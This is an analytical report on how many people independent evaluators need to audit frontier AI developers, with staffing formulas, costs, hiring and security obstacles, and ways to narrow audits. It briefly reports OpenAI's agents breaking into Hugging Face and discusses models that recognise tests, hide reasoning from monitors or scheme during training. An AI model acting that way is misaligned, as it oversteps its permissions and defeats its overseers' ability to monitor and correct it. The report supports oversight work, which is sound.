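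Evaluators could share more computing than they do now. Hugging Face complains that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because each publishes little more than a score. An auditor can't accept the developer's own results unchecked, but with full records it could check a sample and spend its budget on tests nobody has run. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because if every auditor used the same 60 tasks, one leak or badly written scoring program would affect all their audits.

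## How many auditors regular coverage would need

Testing every release from six frontier developers would take about 13 people. Keeping a team of six inside each of those developers all year would take about 45 people, and doing the same at 12 developers would take about 90. METR has 25 technical staff. These totals depend far more on the size of the team and the share of staff time that goes to assessment than on the other assumptions.

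### The formula and its inputs

Staff needed = developers × (standing team + releases per year × staff-weeks per release ÷ 46) ÷ assessment share

The *standing team* is the number of people who work on one developer all year, even when no release is near. A *staff-week* is one person's work for one week. A full-time person works 46 weeks a year after holidays and leave, so dividing staff-weeks by 46 gives staff-years. The part in brackets is therefore the number of full-time assessors that one developer needs. Dividing by the assessment share adds the colleagues who do research, policy and operations. For example, a group that spends 80% of its time on assessments needs 45 people to supply 36 assessors.

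| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 or 12 | Counted: signatories of the White House accord, or companies with a published safety framework |
| Standing team | 0 or 6 | Observed: METR at Anthropic, Apollo at OpenAI |
| Releases per developer per year | 5 | Counted, but a minimum |
| Staff-weeks per release | 10 | Assumed |
| Assessment share | 50% or 80% | Assumed; METR's is now about 20% to 35% |

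The standing team is the best documented of these. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI each have six people, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But both arrangements are new, and nobody has shown that six is the right number. Both groups may have chosen six because they could spare that many.

Ten staff-weeks per release is a guess, but a reasonable one given the published engagements. Three people testing a model for one to four weeks would use three to 12 staff-weeks. The two exercises in which outsiders attacked a company's internal monitoring took three and six staff-weeks. Ten is near the top of the three-to-12 range, which leaves time to investigate a strange result or have two groups test the same model, as METR and Apollo did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

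### From 13 people to 90

With release tests only, the calculation for six developers is:

6 × (0 + 5 × 10 ÷ 46) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 13 people

Assuming three staff-weeks instead of ten gives four people, and assuming 12 gives 16. Either way, a group about the size of METR could do this work, and the existing groups together already do a good part of it. But these tests would not show whether a company had kept its promises.

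With a standing team at each developer and no separate release tests, the calculation is:

6 × 6 ÷ 0.8 = 45 people

Keeping a standing team inside each company would take 45 people for six developers and 90 for 12. This assumes that these teams also test new models as they are released. If other staff did the release tests, six developers would need 53 people, so the number of staff depends mostly on the standing teams and not on how often developers release models.

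The table also includes two lighter kinds of coverage. One is a company-level assessment like METR's Frontier Risk Report every six months, with a guess of 0.3 to 0.6 staff-years per company each time. The other is the yearly compliance audit that Illinois will require, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 staff-years per developer for five to ten developers. Both calculations assume an assessment share of 80%.

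| Coverage | Full-time assessors | Total staff | Cost per year at $400,000 a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit, 5 to 10 developers | 3 to 8 | 4 to 10 | $1.5 million to $4 million |
| Company-level assessment twice a year, 6 developers | 4 to 7 | 5 to 9 | $2 million to $4 million |
| Release tests, 6 developers | 6.5 | 13 | $5 million |
| Standing team of six, 6 developers | 36 | 45 | $18 million |
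| Standing team of six, 12 developers | 72 | 90 | $36 million |

METR has 25 technical staff. That is almost twice as many as the release tests would need, about half of what six standing teams would need, and little more than a quarter of what 12 would need. This comparison overstates METR's capacity, because only about 8 to 14 of its people work on assessments. The five evaluation groups described earlier have perhaps 18 to 32 assessors together. Six standing teams would need 36, so the five groups would fall at least slightly short even if all their assessors dropped their other work.

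The assumed assessment share of 80% is also much higher than any evaluation group's today. At METR's present share of 20% to 35%, six standing teams would need 100 to 180 people. That is probably too many, because a group with more auditors doesn't need proportionally more researchers. METR has roughly 30 people who don't assess developers. If that number stayed the same, 36 assessors would bring its total to about 66 people, a share of 55%, and 72 assessors would bring it to about 100, a share of 71%. So 65 and 100 are more realistic totals for a group like METR than 45 and 90. A new organisation that used other people's tests and did little research of its own could get closer to the lower figures, but it would depend on METR and others to keep writing those tests.

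### What it would cost

The $400,000 per employee is an assumed average that includes benefits and offices. It may be too low for senior people, because METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At $600,000 per person, six standing teams would cost $27 million a year and 12 would cost $54 million.

Neither figure includes computing, which would add $2.4 million for 30 releases at $80,000 each if the evaluators had to pay for it.

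At $400,000 a person, a standing team and its share of support staff cost $3 million a year for each developer. This is a small expense for the companies, equal to 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue above which Illinois requires audits, and the largest developers earn far more. For evaluation groups, the total is large. METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for six standing teams for nearly four years, but METR raised the money for other work as well.

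### Why averages mislead

Thirteen people would be enough for the release tests only if developers spread their releases evenly over the year. They don't, and evaluators can't start testing early. The number of people needed at a busy time is:

Assessors needed = releases tested at once × staff-weeks per release ÷ weeks available

| Releases tested at once | One week to test | Two weeks | Four weeks |
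|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Regular coverage would need an average of 6.5 assessors over the year. Three releases in one week, with two weeks to test each, would need 15, more than the group's entire staff of 13. Even if everyone stopped their research, they could cover the three releases only if each developer allowed at least 2.3 weeks for testing.

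Four models came out in the first three days of September 2026. Testing each one for two weeks before release would have taken 20 assessors in the second half of August and almost none the week after. September may not have been unusual. At Thanksgiving, thezvi said in his weekly update *AI #196* that he had not yet written up the capabilities of OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 or given Google's Gemini Neon the coverage it probably deserved.

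Some tests would overlap even if companies chose their release dates independently. Suppose that 30 releases fall at random through the year and each takes three weeks to test. An average of about 1.7 tests (30 × 3 ÷ 52) would then be in progress at any time. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for how often random events coincide, three or more tests would overlap about 25% of the time, and four or more about 10%. A group with enough assessors for three tests at once, about ten people, would be overloaded for about five weeks a year, yet on average more than 40% of its capacity would go unused. Real releases cluster more than random ones because companies compete.

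An evaluation group can use quiet weeks for research, which is one reason a low assessment share isn't simply waste. But staff who must leave a research project whenever a company announces a model will take longer to finish it. Large groups handle peaks better than small ones. If three four-person groups each serve two developers, one can be overloaded while another waits for work.

Workload can peak for reasons other than releases. METR published five assessments between 22 September and 5 November 2026: a pre-release evaluation, two reviews of risk reports, an exercise against OpenAI's monitoring and, on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studies how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It also moved six people into Anthropic during that period. In the previous twelve weeks, the main assessment it published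 was the Hugging Face investigation, which nobody could have scheduled.

Standing teams avoid part of the problem because they are already inside the company when a model arrives. But if other developers copied Anthropic's confidentiality terms, a team at a company with little to test couldn't spend a week helping the team at a busier one. In September 2026, when its chief executive was promising the public closer scrutiny, Anthropic released three models. At ten staff-weeks each, testing them would have taken 30 staff-weeks, more than the roughly 26 that a team of six has in a month.

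Company-level assessments like METR's Frontier Risk Report avoid these peaks, but a dangerous model might appear a week after one ended.

### Banks, nuclear plants and financial audits

Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners at the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those teams are much bigger than six people. In 2012, when JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on trades made in London, about 110 examiners worked inside the bank. Roughly 70 were from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

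JPMorgan also had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 for each of its 110 resident examiners. At that ratio, an AI company with 5,000 employees would get two examiners, so METR's team is large by this measure. The ratio isn't a good guide either, though. The 110 residents did not stop the London trades, and most of a bank's employees do routine work under long-established rules, so an examiner can check a sample of loans without understanding each borrower. At an AI company, a few dozen people may decide how to train the model, and their methods can change within months.

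The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant, where several hundred people usually work. Specialists from regional offices also visit to inspect particular systems. Two residents can be enough because the plant changes slowly, its design has already been through licensing, and the inspectors follow detailed procedures. An evaluator embedded at an AI company has none of these advantages yet.

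Financial audits take far more time than AI audits. The largest American companies pay their auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. Assuming, for illustration, a $30 million fee and an average rate of $300 an hour, an audit would take 100,000 hours, or about 54 staff-years. Much of this is routine checking by junior accountants, and a global company's accounts have far more entries than a safety framework has commitments. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and American listed companies must have their accounts audited every year. If it lists, it may well have more people checking its revenue than checking whether its models are safe.

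Putting these team sizes into the formula, with six developers and an assessment share of 80%, gives very different answers:

| Model for the team | People per company | Staff for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, residents only | 2 | 15 |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | 45 |
| Large financial audit (illustrative) | 54 | About 400 |
| JPMorgan in 2012 | 110 | 825 |

The highest figure is 55 times the lowest, while covering 12 developers instead of six only doubles the number of staff needed. Getting a firm number therefore requires first deciding which of these jobs AI auditing resembles.

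### Stein and colleagues' estimate

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison more systematically. It covers nine audit regimes, mostly American, including airworthiness checks on civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of medical software, and audits of listed companies' annual reports. For each industry, it examines whether government or private firms do the auditing and how many staff the government needs for its part.

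They scored every regime on conditions that might explain the difference, including how severe and uncertain the risks are, how concentrated the industry is, how hard it is for an auditor to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They used a measurable stand-in for each condition, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and the market salary for how rare the auditors' skills are. They found that governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves, and to employ more people for it, where the risks are serious and a few companies dominate the industry, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private auditors do most of the work where there are many firms and a mistake does less harm, as with radio devices.

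To estimate staffing for AI, they scaled each regime's government staff numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They concluded that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI is about as critical and concentrated as those high-risk industries. They also assumed that some audits would need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat.

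Suppose that auditors examined one threat in each of the four risk areas that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover, with a dozen people per threat. Covering six developers would take 4 × 12 × 6, or 288, people working all year. If each examination took three months, the work would take 72 staff-years, the same as standing teams of six at 12 developers. So Stein and colleagues' estimate in the hundreds is closer to the formula's results than it looks, although they reached it by scaling up from other industries, not by counting threats.

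They call the result a first, simplistic estimate and admit that the size of an industry doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue tripled, scaling by revenue would triple the number of auditors, even if the same five companies were building the most capable models. Their case studies also describe how governments staff these regimes, not whether the staffing works, so copying it could reproduce a shortage of auditors.

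Skills are another difference. Stein and colleagues recorded a salary of $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst and classed the job as medium specialisation. METR's top advertised salary is four times higher. A government that hired hundreds of people at METR's salaries would spend far more than nuclear regulators do on the same number of staff, but if it paid nuclear salaries, it might struggle to hire any of METR's researchers.

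Stein and colleagues also expected sudden increases in demand from new labs, models and risks. They suggest that public bodies keep spare staff or a pool of accredited outside experts they can call on quickly. This would help with the extra work around releases. A group that needed 20 assessors for two weeks and six for the rest of the month could borrow the other 14, provided they had already passed the developers' security checks.

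### Whether six people can audit a frontier developer

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who thinks small evaluation groups can't audit frontier developers regularly, called METR's team "a pilot" in Global Security Mag and said the test would be whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the same arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The two views don't really conflict, since Strand was praising the access and Krell was objecting to how few people have it.

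The best reply to Krell is that a small expert team can check a small set of claims well. METR's six people supply about 276 staff-weeks a year, or 1,380 working days. A complete compliance audit of the kind Illinois will require might take 175 of those days, or about an eighth of the team's time. It would check a framework's 30 commitments against the company's records, along with the transparency reports for 11 releases. Apollo plans to spend about 110 working days on each of the four claims it will test at OpenAI. At that rate, METR's team could use the rest of its year to test about 11 claims in similar depth.

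Eleven claims a year is far more than outsiders have tested at any AI company so far. But Anthropic also releases about 11 models a year, so if each claim needed fresh evidence for every new model, the team could keep only one claim up to date. For the other ten, it would have to rely on the company's word that they still held, or on quick checks for signs that something had changed.

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn about one question using about 11 weeks of internal data (mid-August to late October) and interviews with employees. According to Scripps News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of these conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly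 how much AI was speeding up the research. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

More people probably wouldn't have made METR's answer much more certain. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about some of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement in those places, however many people it sends.

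A narrow audit can also fail because of who chose the claims. Apollo agreed on its four claims with OpenAI, and OpenAI gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. That is a useful question, but if OpenAI's most serious problem were in its security or in how managers approve a release, none of these teams would be looking there. If six people were free to interview employees, which Sydney Von Arx considers essential, they could at least learn which claims they should test.

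Krell's test is harder to pass than it sounds because each claim may take longer to check as models become more capable, even if they don't have more claims to check. If a model recognises tests or can hide its reasoning from a monitor, evaluators have to design better tests and look for evidence in training data and internal use. If the time per claim doubled, the same six people could check about five claims a year instead of 11. The team would need about five more people to keep up at Anthropic alone, and close to 40 more in total if the same happened at all six developers.

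## Obstacles to hiring, training and trusting more auditors

An evaluation group that receives money today to hire ten more assessors will probably gain only about three staff-years of work in the first year. The group has to find people, train them and show developers that they can keep secrets, and much of that work falls on staff who would otherwise be doing assessments. Higher pay shortens the search but does little about the delays that depend on developers, who decide which outsiders to let in and what to show them.

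### Finding people

METR's advertised salaries have risen quickly. In April 2025 the range was $158,000 to $276,000 a year. By March 2026 the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000. By June METR (2026) was offering technical staff $285,548 to $503,116, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. The jobs may not be identical, but the middle of the range rose from about $217,000 to $394,000 in 14 months. At those midpoints, $10 million would have covered about 46 salaries in 2025 and 25 in 2026.

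Apollo pays less: in September 2026 it offered a research scientist $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco or £136,000 to £258,000 in London, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. Apollo can also offer shares, according to its August advertisement, *AI Security Researcher*. METR can't, because it is a nonprofit.

Shares are probably the main difference between METR's pay and a developer's. METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs", which may well be true of salaries alone. In a hypothetical case, an engineer could earn a $400,000 salary at either place, but the developer would add $400,000 a year in shares that doubled in value before she could sell them. METR would then pay her a third as much as the developer. An evaluation group can't close a gap like that by raising salaries a little.

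Some people will accept the lower pay because they worry about AI, and there may be more of them than the size of the evaluation groups suggests. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). She guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier labs. If one signer in 50 moved to an evaluation group, about 28 people would move, more than METR's whole technical staff. But signing a petition is much easier than giving up a job, so even one in 50 may be optimistic.

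People also leave evaluation groups for developers. Tomek Korbak, then at Britain's AISI, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, were the lead authors of an influential 2025 paper on monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI. Other people move within the field. Ryan Greenblatt, for years a senior researcher at Redwood, now appears on METR's staff list. His move may well make METR better at its work, but it doesn't give the five groups an extra assessor.

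METR is also looking for unusual combinations of skills. In August 2026 it advertised for people to investigate incidents inside AI companies, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* requires candidates to have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, be able to trace an intruder through cloud systems, and understand how companies train and deploy frontier models. Few people can do all three. Apollo explicitly did not require a background in AI safety for its own security job, because it would rather teach safety to a security specialist than teach security to a safety specialist. That gives Apollo far more candidates but also more training to do.

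METR has nevertheless grown. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it said it was "investing heavily in hiring", and between March and June it hired researchers from top PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. It also made contractors permanent, which adds less capacity than hiring new people because the contractors already worked for METR. An advertisement online in April 2025 listed about 12 people on its technical team. If that was up to date, the team roughly doubled to 25 in 19 months, growing by about eight people a year. Standing teams at six developers would need 36 assessors, and METR has 8 to 14. Filling that gap at eight a year would take about three years, even if every new hire became an assessor.

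In May, Apollo Research announced a plan to grow its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of 2026, which meant adding about one person a month. That is a little faster than the whole company was hiring in late 2024. But Apollo was also offering transfers from London, which would not add to its total staff. The office was hiring for its monitoring team as well as for scheming research, so some of the new people will build a product.

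Hiring takes weeks. METR's process can include a coding test, a take-home task, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. Apollo warned applicants in December 2025 that it might take several weeks to reply "even if you are a great fit", according to Jobijoba's *Evals research scientist / engineer*. Hiring from abroad can take longer still, but METR, as a nonprofit, can sponsor H-1B visas, the usual American visa for skilled workers, without entering the annual lottery. For-profit companies generally have to enter it, so Apollo may have made it harder to bring foreign researchers to the US by becoming a company.

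### Training them

METR and Apollo have not published how long a new evaluator takes to become useful. Some training happens before hiring. Apollo Research's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advises applicants to prepare by building tests for AI agents in Inspect, an open-source toolkit. Someone who has done this can probably start running standard tests within weeks. Learning to judge whether a company's argument about its own model is sound surely takes much longer.

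A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that a group gets the money for ten assessors on 1 January and takes four months to recruit them. They work at half speed for their first six months and at full speed for the last two months of the year:

10 × (6 months × ½ + 2 months) ÷ 12 ≈ 4.2 staff-years

If each of them also takes up one day a week of an experienced colleague's time during those six months, that costs one staff-year:

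10 × 1/5 × 6/12 = 1 staff-year

The group is left with about 3.2 staff-years in the first year, compared with ten in the second. If the new people needed only three months to learn the job, the first-year figure would rise to 4.9, still less than half the second-year figure. All of these inputs are guesses.

The one staff-year needed to train ten people may be the harder part to find. If four of METR's 8 to 14 assessors are experienced enough to train others, the training would take a quarter of their time for the year, and they also lead assessments and negotiate with developers. METR seems to expect this conflict, because it wants its cyber investigators to practise, build tools and help hire more people between investigations.

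Confidentiality makes it harder to learn from colleagues. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation may see what the model writes, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), so a newcomer can't study the records of recent tests of unreleased models. METR can instead train people on public models, or pair a newcomer with an experienced assessor inside a developer. But a developer that admits two outsiders would probably prefer two experienced ones.

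A group also needs procedures that work when its best people are busy. In a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR acknowledged that it did not yet run its evaluations with "the scale, reliability, and speed necessary" for formal roles in regulation. Ten more researchers alone would not fix this. METR was hiring engineers to make its tests faster and more dependable, which has to happen before a regulator could rely on a fixed schedule.

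Certification could, in principle, be a quicker way to get more auditors. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, described two new certification programmes that included training in AI auditing, and expected more to compete with them. They worried that providers would cut quality to offer training faster and more cheaply, and proposed that governments set minimum standards. Their warning was about AI audits in general, many of which are simpler than audits of frontier developers. It applies at least as strongly to frontier audits, because hardly anyone has done enough of them to know what a certificate should test.

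### Conflicts of interest

Former employees are often the people who know a developer best, and many own its shares. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. It also refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as investments or unrelated grants from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports. This gives METR more freedom to use a former employee's knowledge, but leaves readers to decide how much the conflict matters.

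Recusal is a bigger problem for a small group than for a large firm, especially in combination with confidentiality rules. For example, a group might have 12 assessors, six of whom work inside one developer and can't share what they learn. If two of the other six must recuse themselves from auditing a second developer because they own shares in it, four people are left to do that audit, and one of those may be a biologist when the audit needs a security specialist.

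An evaluator can remove the conflict by selling the shares. Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote that she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise "real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work. She probably gave up a lot of money, given how much OpenAI's value has grown since. Others may not be able to sell quickly, because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it. If Anthropic goes public, its former employees will find it much easier to sell and join an evaluation group without a conflict.

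When she left OpenAI, Barnes also signed a release in which she promised not to criticise the company. She has since had legal advice that the agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. Even so, a former employee who is unsure whether the company could sue her for true criticism is in an awkward position to audit it.

Rules about future jobs are harder to write. An evaluator who earns $300,000 and could earn several times that at a developer has some reason not to annoy one. Apollo's published rule covers financial interests, but it is unclear whether hoping to be hired would count. A group could ban staff from joining a company for a year after assessing it, but some good candidates would refuse to accept both lower pay and fewer job options.

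### Keeping developers' secrets

A group that assesses several competing developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. It checks candidates' backgrounds and gives each new employee one-to-one training, including mock questioning in which someone tries to get secrets out of them. Its list of easy mistakes includes betting on public prediction markets about subjects where staff may have inside knowledge.

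These precautions did not prevent two incidents in 2026, which METR described in August. The first was the theft of the key that gave an attacker about $600,000 of free model use. A METR researcher had put AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. An AI had written most of the app, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login for several days. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' secrets, so the key gave access only to models that any customer could use.

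The second incident came closer to developers' data. In early May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. They tried stolen passwords and tried to trick staff into revealing their own. METR had also left one of its databases open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but some data from sensitive ones had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR believes the attackers never discovered the flaw, although they had briefly probed the same page.

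METR's response shows how security measures can delay an auditor's other work. After a tip that it was a target, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. Anyone who needed that data presumably had to wait, in the same month that METR published its Frontier Risk Report. The shutdown did not reveal the flaw, and METR put the vulnerable page back online a few days later.

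METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems and set stricter rules on putting company data on personal machines. It hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer, and bought more help from an outside security firm. Two security staff would be 5% of a group of about 40, not counting the hours everyone else spends on approvals and checks. Smaller groups have to do much of the same security work. SecureBio or Transluce would need a security specialist as much as METR does, and that one person could be a tenth of its staff.

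Growth also makes secrets harder to keep. The barriers between projects limited the damage in March because the careless researcher had no valuable information to lose. If METR gave all its assessors access to everything, it could move them between developers as needed, but one mistake would put several companies' secrets at risk. Developers would probably not agree to such broad access anyway.

### Negotiating access

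OpenAI signed its first four agreements 65 days after Sam Altman promised employee-like access, and Anthropic announced METR's arrangement 33 days after making its own promise. Transluce's work at OpenAI will last six weeks, which is shorter than the wait for it. The scope of METR's second assessment at OpenAI was still undecided when OpenAI announced the programme.

Not all of that time was spent negotiating, and nobody has published how many hours the talks took. If two senior people from each of the four groups spent a day a week on them for nine weeks, that would be 72 person-days, more than twice what METR and Redwood spent testing OpenAI's monitors. A staff lawyer can save researchers some of that time, and Apollo began looking for its first full-time legal employee at the end of 2025. But the researchers still have to decide whether a proposed limit would spoil the assessment.

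OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October has made auditors' access to developers' staff more delicate. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang, the third, warned that employees who work closely with outside groups "could be next".

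OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that the three employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had published, and that it was still committed to outside evaluators. The company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. Without seeing OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the firings were a justified response to a leak or a punishment for being outspoken.

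The dispute could slow down evaluators whether or not the three mishandled information. If they did, OpenAI has a reason to control contact with outsiders more tightly, and evaluators will spend more time getting approval for each conversation. If they didn't, employees have learned that they can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator. The three said in their letter that former colleagues were already afraid, although they are not neutral witnesses.

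OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by writing down what its employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Evaluation groups could make such a promise a condition of working with a developer. But they have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes the terms can choose another evaluator. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from June 2026, describes METR, Apollo and Transluce as surviving "on whatever access they can negotiate".

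### What money can fix within a year

A group with enough money can raise salaries and hire a recruiter, a lawyer and security staff within a few months, so a year is plenty of time to overcome these obstacles. METR took several of these steps in 2026.

New auditors can finish training in the year they join only if they join early in it. A group can train more of them at once by doing fewer assessments in the meantime, which may be worthwhile in 2027 if Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If METR began recruiting when it announced its $71 million in August 2026, its first large intake would, on the assumptions above, be fully useful around June 2027, about six months before those audits begin.

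Money helps much less with the shortage of experienced people. If donors doubled every group's budget tomorrow, the groups would mostly bid against each other and the developers for the same few candidates, and salaries would rise faster than staff numbers. Some of METR's recent pay increases may already reflect this competition. Donors could pay to train more researchers and security specialists, but the trainees would need several years before they could lead an audit. Money could prevent some recusals, because a group could compensate recruits for selling their shares early, but only if the developer allows the sale.

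Donations can't get auditors access that a developer doesn't want to give. If METR grew enough to put ten people inside OpenAI instead of two, all ten would still need OpenAI's permission to talk to an employee.

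## Ways to reduce the work in each audit

Evaluation groups could plausibly cover six frontier developers with about 33 people instead of 53 if they did less work per developer. Most of the saving would come from keeping smaller teams at the companies that seem to pose less risk. Skipping tests of minor releases and having AI models do some of the reading would save far fewer staff, because release tests are a small part of the total. Any of these changes could take effect sooner than hiring more people, but each would leave something unchecked.

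### Assessing the company instead of each model

METR argues for periodic company-level assessment because much of the evidence about misaligned AI comes from a company's training and monitoring rather than from tests of a single model. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR asked what the agents inside a company could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. Testing a single model mostly answers the first question. For the second, METR relied more on real incidents and on what the companies' training rewarded, and put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. The third question is about monitoring. A company's training methods and monitors serve many models, so evaluators who have examined them once don't have to start again with each release.

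Replacing release tests with two assessments a year would save more work at companies that release models more often. At 0.3 to 0.6 staff-years each, the two assessments would take 28 to 55 staff-weeks per company, about as much work as testing three to six releases at ten staff-weeks each. Anthropic releases about 11 models a year, so the change would save between half and three quarters of the work. xAI releases about three a year, so the change would save almost nothing and might add work.

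Periodic assessments can miss major releases that fall between them. In the four months between METR's first and second assessments, from April to July 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR filled part of the gap in June by testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and could reuse the questionnaire from the company-level assessment.

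Another way to reduce the work is to make one assessment cover later models. In its 2025 pilot sabotage report, which METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that its conclusion, a very low risk of sabotage, also applied to future models within a specified scope. Under a rule like this, evaluators would only have to confirm that a new model was within the scope, which might take a few days. A model outside it would need a new assessment, but deciding which models are outside is difficult. A developer with a launch date has a reason to call every model a small step, so the scope should probably depend on things that outsiders can measure, such as the events on AISI's list.

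METR's argument is about misalignment, and it works less well for misuse. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, much of the danger begins on the day the public can use it. The danger also depends on the information that particular model can provide, so somebody still has to test each new model for this.

Company-level assessments also draw their broader conclusions from messier evidence. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variance to the result.

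### Checking a short list of claims

At the end of September 2026, Apollo Research proposed a framework for embedded evaluations in which evaluators test specific claims and report publicly on them. The next day, it published four claims that it thinks every *safety case* about scheming must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Evaluators can start with a claim, work out what evidence would show that it was false, and ask for that evidence. For example, to test whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developer, they need training data and reward signals but not customer contracts. This saves reading time, and it may shorten negotiations because the developer can see why the evaluators want each item. It also shows readers of the audit what the work was meant to establish. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state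 which claim they designed a test to check.

METR, for example, reviewed only the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It took the major claims one at a time and asked, among other things, whether Anthropic had given enough information to support each one. It could also use non-public evidence that Anthropic had shared for other projects, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review apparently led Anthropic to revise its argument, because METR published a second version that accounted for the planned changes. So a narrow review can lead a company to correct its argument, but METR had to do part of the work twice.

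In July, Apollo Research proposed *training-run assessments*, which would involve testing intermediate versions of a model, inspecting training data and reviewing the developer's decisions. It expects these three jobs to need different skills, possibly from different outside groups.

Testing intermediate versions could take the least staff time. The evaluators would send a fixed set of tests to the developer, which would run them and return the results. One set could serve all six developers with little extra staff time. But the evaluators couldn't follow up a strange answer, and they would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly, so Apollo prefers direct access to the intermediate versions, although that takes more staff time.

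Tests can't show whether a model schemed during training and earned rewards for it. To find out, someone has to inspect the training data, which is slow and exposes some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests that evaluators start by finding two versions of the model from nearby points in training that behave very differently, then inspect only the data used between them. Evaluators could also write instructions for an AI model that grades training data, have the developer run it, and receive only the scores, but Apollo doubts that they could write good instructions without seeing some raw data.

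In a review of decisions, the developer would log what went wrong during training and how it responded, and the evaluators would read the log. This exposes fewer secrets than inspecting data. But Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much, so even with a complete log, the evaluators might have no standard to judge it by.

All of this can happen during training. Apollo expects no delays to releases, and evaluators would have fewer weeks when several companies wanted results at once. Apollo also argues that an outside group could spread its research costs across several developers, but only if such assessments became normal practice.

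Any list of claims leaves out problems that its authors didn't think of. A list can also depend on an unstated assumption that the evaluators would have found a problem if there had been one. Redwood Research calls such assumptions reliability claims and has criticised Anthropic and METR for relying on them. Anthropic used one to conclude that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, though it was only "moderately confident" in the claim. METR relied on them in its Frontier Risk Report.

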